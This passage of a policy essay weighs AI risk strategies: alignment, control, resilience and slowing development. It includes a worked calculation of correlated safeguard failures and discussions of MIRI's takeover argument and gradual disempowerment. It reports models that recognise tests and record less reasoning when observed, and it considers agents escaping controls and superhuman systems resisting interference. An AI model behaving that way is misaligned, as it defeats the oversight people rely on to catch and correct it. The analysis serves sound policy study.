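Others object to who is proposing the plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei wants to help set the pace of a race that Anthropic is winning. Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI notes that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, which would have let the government block models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. Legislators should pay more attention to the bills Anthropic supports than to its chief executive's essays, though these objections don't make Amodei's proposals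 wrong.

### MIRI's case against building superhuman systems

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, holds that nobody should build superhuman AI with present methods, quickly or slowly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI set out the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Yudkowsky and Soares's first premise is that developers cannot choose a model's goals directly, so it may learn the wrong ones, like the AI system that went to the coin's old spot. Their second premise is that a superhuman system with the wrong goals would have both a reason and the ability to stop people from interfering. Developers would therefore get no second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman systems, enforced through control of the most advanced computer chips.

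The first premise has good support, at least for today's models. Critics mostly dispute the second because, like Garriga-Alonso, they expect developers to correct each model's faults before a much stronger one arrives. That expectation would fail if a single step in capability were so large that people could not recover from the first failure that followed. Tests on current models cannot settle whether such a step will occur, because these models are not capable enough to win a conflict with humans.

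A halt would also have to bind every country that can build the necessary data centres, and last until someone finds a better method. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until federal rules are in place.

### Do several safeguards add up?

A government that cannot decide between these positions could do some of everything, following the principle of defence in depth. How much this helps depends on how often the safeguards fail together.

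Suppose three safeguards protect a bank's payments from a misbehaving agent: the agent's training, a monitor and a limit on transfers. Each fails 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1 per cent of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that a shared cause defeats all three in 5 per cent of cases, while each still fails 10 per cent of the time overall.

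- In the other 95 per cent of cases, each safeguard fails at a rate of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3 per cent.
- All three then fail by coincidence in 0.95 × 0.053³ of all cases, or about 0.014 per cent.
- Adding the shared cause gives a joint failure rate of about 5.01 per cent, fifty times the rate for independent safeguards.

A bank that tested each safeguard separately would measure a 10 per cent failure rate in both situations and could not tell them apart, so it has to test the safeguards together. If the shared cause exists, 100 joint tests would have a better than 99 per cent chance of producing at least one complete failure. But the tests have to include the shared cause, and they may not if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.

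Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would leave the joint failure rate at about 5 per cent. A fourth safeguard that failed half the time, but for unrelated reasons, would cut the rate to about 2.5 per cent. The bank would therefore benefit more from a clerk who phones customers, even a careless one, than from another AI monitor of the same kind.

Several shared causes are plausible:

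- One family of models may do both the work and the oversight, as when Claude searched the records of Claude models. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano expects this reliance to grow, because people will find much of AI development too hard to follow.
- Tests and monitoring can weaken together. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, notes that Astra, which often recognised tests, also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.
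- One false belief can disable several safeguards, as when Anthropic thought its test machines had no internet access.
- A deadline can weaken everything at once. Managers who fear a rival's release may shorten the tests, widen the agent's permissions and leave the alarms for later.

Slower development would directly ease only the last of these. Resilience measures can also share a weakness with the other approaches, for instance if a hospital's emergency plan relies on the same model that has just failed.

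### Harms that each approach leaves uncovered

| Approach | What it addresses best | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Systems that pursue the wrong aims | Owners who use obedient systems to do harm or gain power |
| Control | Agents that break limits inside an organisation that watches them | Privately run open-weight models; systems whose work nobody can judge |
| Resilience | Damage that society can survive and repair | Harm too fast or too large to recover from |
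| Slower development | Capabilities that nobody is ready for | Harm from existing models; developers who do not slow down |

Success with alignment could make one of these harms worse. The researcher Stephen Casper told the interviewer Liron Shapira that he would prefer less alignment research. He worries less about extinction than about a handful of companies using extremely powerful AI to weaken the public. An AI system that reliably obeys its owner would help such a company. Casper favours slower development, along with taxes and regulation to restrain the companies. His worry is a good reason to ask whose instructions a system will follow, but not a sufficient reason to leave systems misaligned, because misaligned systems may also hurt people other than their owners.

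Unlike any of the four positions, Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, puts resilience first. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so he sees the main danger as a series of separate harms that society can prepare for. He would combine resilience with promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes, and with enough US investment to avoid falling far behind.

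Mazarr's strategy depends on AI developing as gradually as he predicts. If Christiano is right that superintelligence might arrive within a year, there could be too little time to carry it out. A repair programme for hospitals can take six months, and it deals with only one kind of attack.

### Losing influence without an incident

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose nearly all influence over their own societies even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, no agent broke its limits and no attack succeeded.

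One argument is that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, which most of them earn by working. Governments have a reason to listen to citizens whose work funds the state.

If AI does the work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff will lose to one that replaces them. As wages shrink, people's preferences have less effect on what companies produce. A government funded by taxes on AI profits depends less on its citizens. Companies that gain can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. People might still be well off for a while, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy that AI systems use more profitably.

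Each decision to replace a person with AI would be legal and probably sensible for whoever made it, so there would be no incident to contain, no monitor would raise an alarm, and no reporting law would apply. Aligning each system with its owner would not help either. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this process.

Slower development might only postpone the loss of most paid work. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed a slowdown based on an agreement between the United States and China. Even under his plan, only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

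Kapoor and Narayanan's original 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute suggests a reply. They argue that technologies spread only as fast as organisations can change. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because owners had to redesign their factories around it. Where mistakes are costly, as in medicine, regulation slows adoption further. They also expect people to move into work that machines do not do, which will increasingly mean controlling AI. On this view, voters would have decades to notice that they were losing influence, and could tax AI profits or spread ownership more widely while their votes still counted.

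The reply is more convincing about how fast the change will happen than about where it will lead. Electric motors replaced muscle power, but factories still needed people to think. If AI systems can also supervise other AI systems, the new jobs may not need people. A slow change is also easy to ignore, because no single year looks like an emergency. A government can at least track the share of national income that goes to workers and the share of its revenue that comes from taxing them.

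### What a delay buys if others carry on

The value of a delay depends entirely on how people use the time. Amodei would use it for alignment research, Christiano would use it to protect model weights, and a hospital would use it to install software patches.

The main drawback of slower development is that AI's benefits would arrive later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, many people would die for each year of delay, although his forecast is as unproven as the forecasts of disaster. Less would be lost if a slowdown applied only to training more powerful systems. Rodriguez points out that people could keep using today's models, which could still do a great deal for science and medicine.

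A developer that slows down alone also loses ground to its rivals. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's second essay, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Meanwhile, Anthropic was postponing the training of its next model.

According to the same account, Amodei thinks US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown of a year or two in the United States alone would use up that lead, so his plan depends on China slowing down too. He hopes to achieve this through agreement and limits on chip exports. The Toda Peace Institute, replying to an earlier essay of his, argued that democracies cannot manage risks on this scale alone, and proposed giving an international body the power to restrict the most dangerous systems.

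But a rival that can catch up with the leader may not be able to overtake it. thezvi thinks the US lead is larger than Amodei suggests, because Chinese companies might not push the frontier much further on their own. To the extent that rivals advance by copying or stealing from the leader, slowing the leader slows them too, as long as the leader also protects its model weights.

Open-weight developers raise a similar problem, because postponing training gives alignment research more time but may leave less time for adaptation. Suppose open-weight developers are five months behind a leading developer, and the leader waits three extra months to train a model with a new hacking capability. If the open-weight developers depend on copying the leader, they are delayed by three months too, and the adaptation window is still five months. If they work independently, they reach the capability on the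 original date, and the window shrinks to two months. The leader can avoid shortening the window by training the model on time and postponing only its general release, while defenders use it.

US President Donald Trump strongly opposes a general slowdown and any binding regulation of AI, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives to override his veto. The Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even if they all voted to override, they would need 11 more votes in the Senate and up to 40 more in the House.

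Wiblin cites polling in which 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. But he sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as requiring companies to protect their model weights before they train more powerful models. Christiano's case for a pause also depends most on this step.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, does not support a general slowdown either. ETV Bharat reported in September that he had implied one was unnecessary and had pointed to Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. But a general rule would matter most for a company that chose not to delay.

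### What should change the balance

A government can start work on all four approaches without settling these disputes, but it should decide in advance what would make it change its priorities. These observations would be good reasons:

- Most incidents still come from forgotten permissions and unchecked connections. Effort should go to control, especially to liability and inspections that make companies use the methods they already have.
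- Agents break out even though independent inspectors had found the controls sound. Extra spending on the same controls would then achieve less, and the case for alignment research and slower development becomes stronger.
- Outside testers repeatedly design new kinds of test and find that new models pass them. This would be good evidence that alignment methods generalise, and a reason to ease limits on development. Passing tests built from old incidents would be much weaker evidence.
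- Developers can no longer follow their models' reasoning, or cannot tell whether a model recognises a test. They should slow down until they have another source of evidence.
- New generations of models arrive faster than outsiders can test them. AISI took five months to build its hardened network, so a new generation every three months would be too fast for tests of that kind. Regulators should then lengthen the waiting period.
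- Someone steals the weights of a leading model, or open-weight models catch up faster than hospitals can install patches. Restricting the leading developers would then protect society less, and money should move to resilience.
- The United States and China find a way to check each other's compliance with limits on training. This would remove much of the cost of slowing down, because neither would have to rely on the other's promise.
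- Workers' share of national income falls steadily while incidents remain rare. More monitoring would not help. Legislators would need to look at taxation, ownership and the decisions that only people may make.
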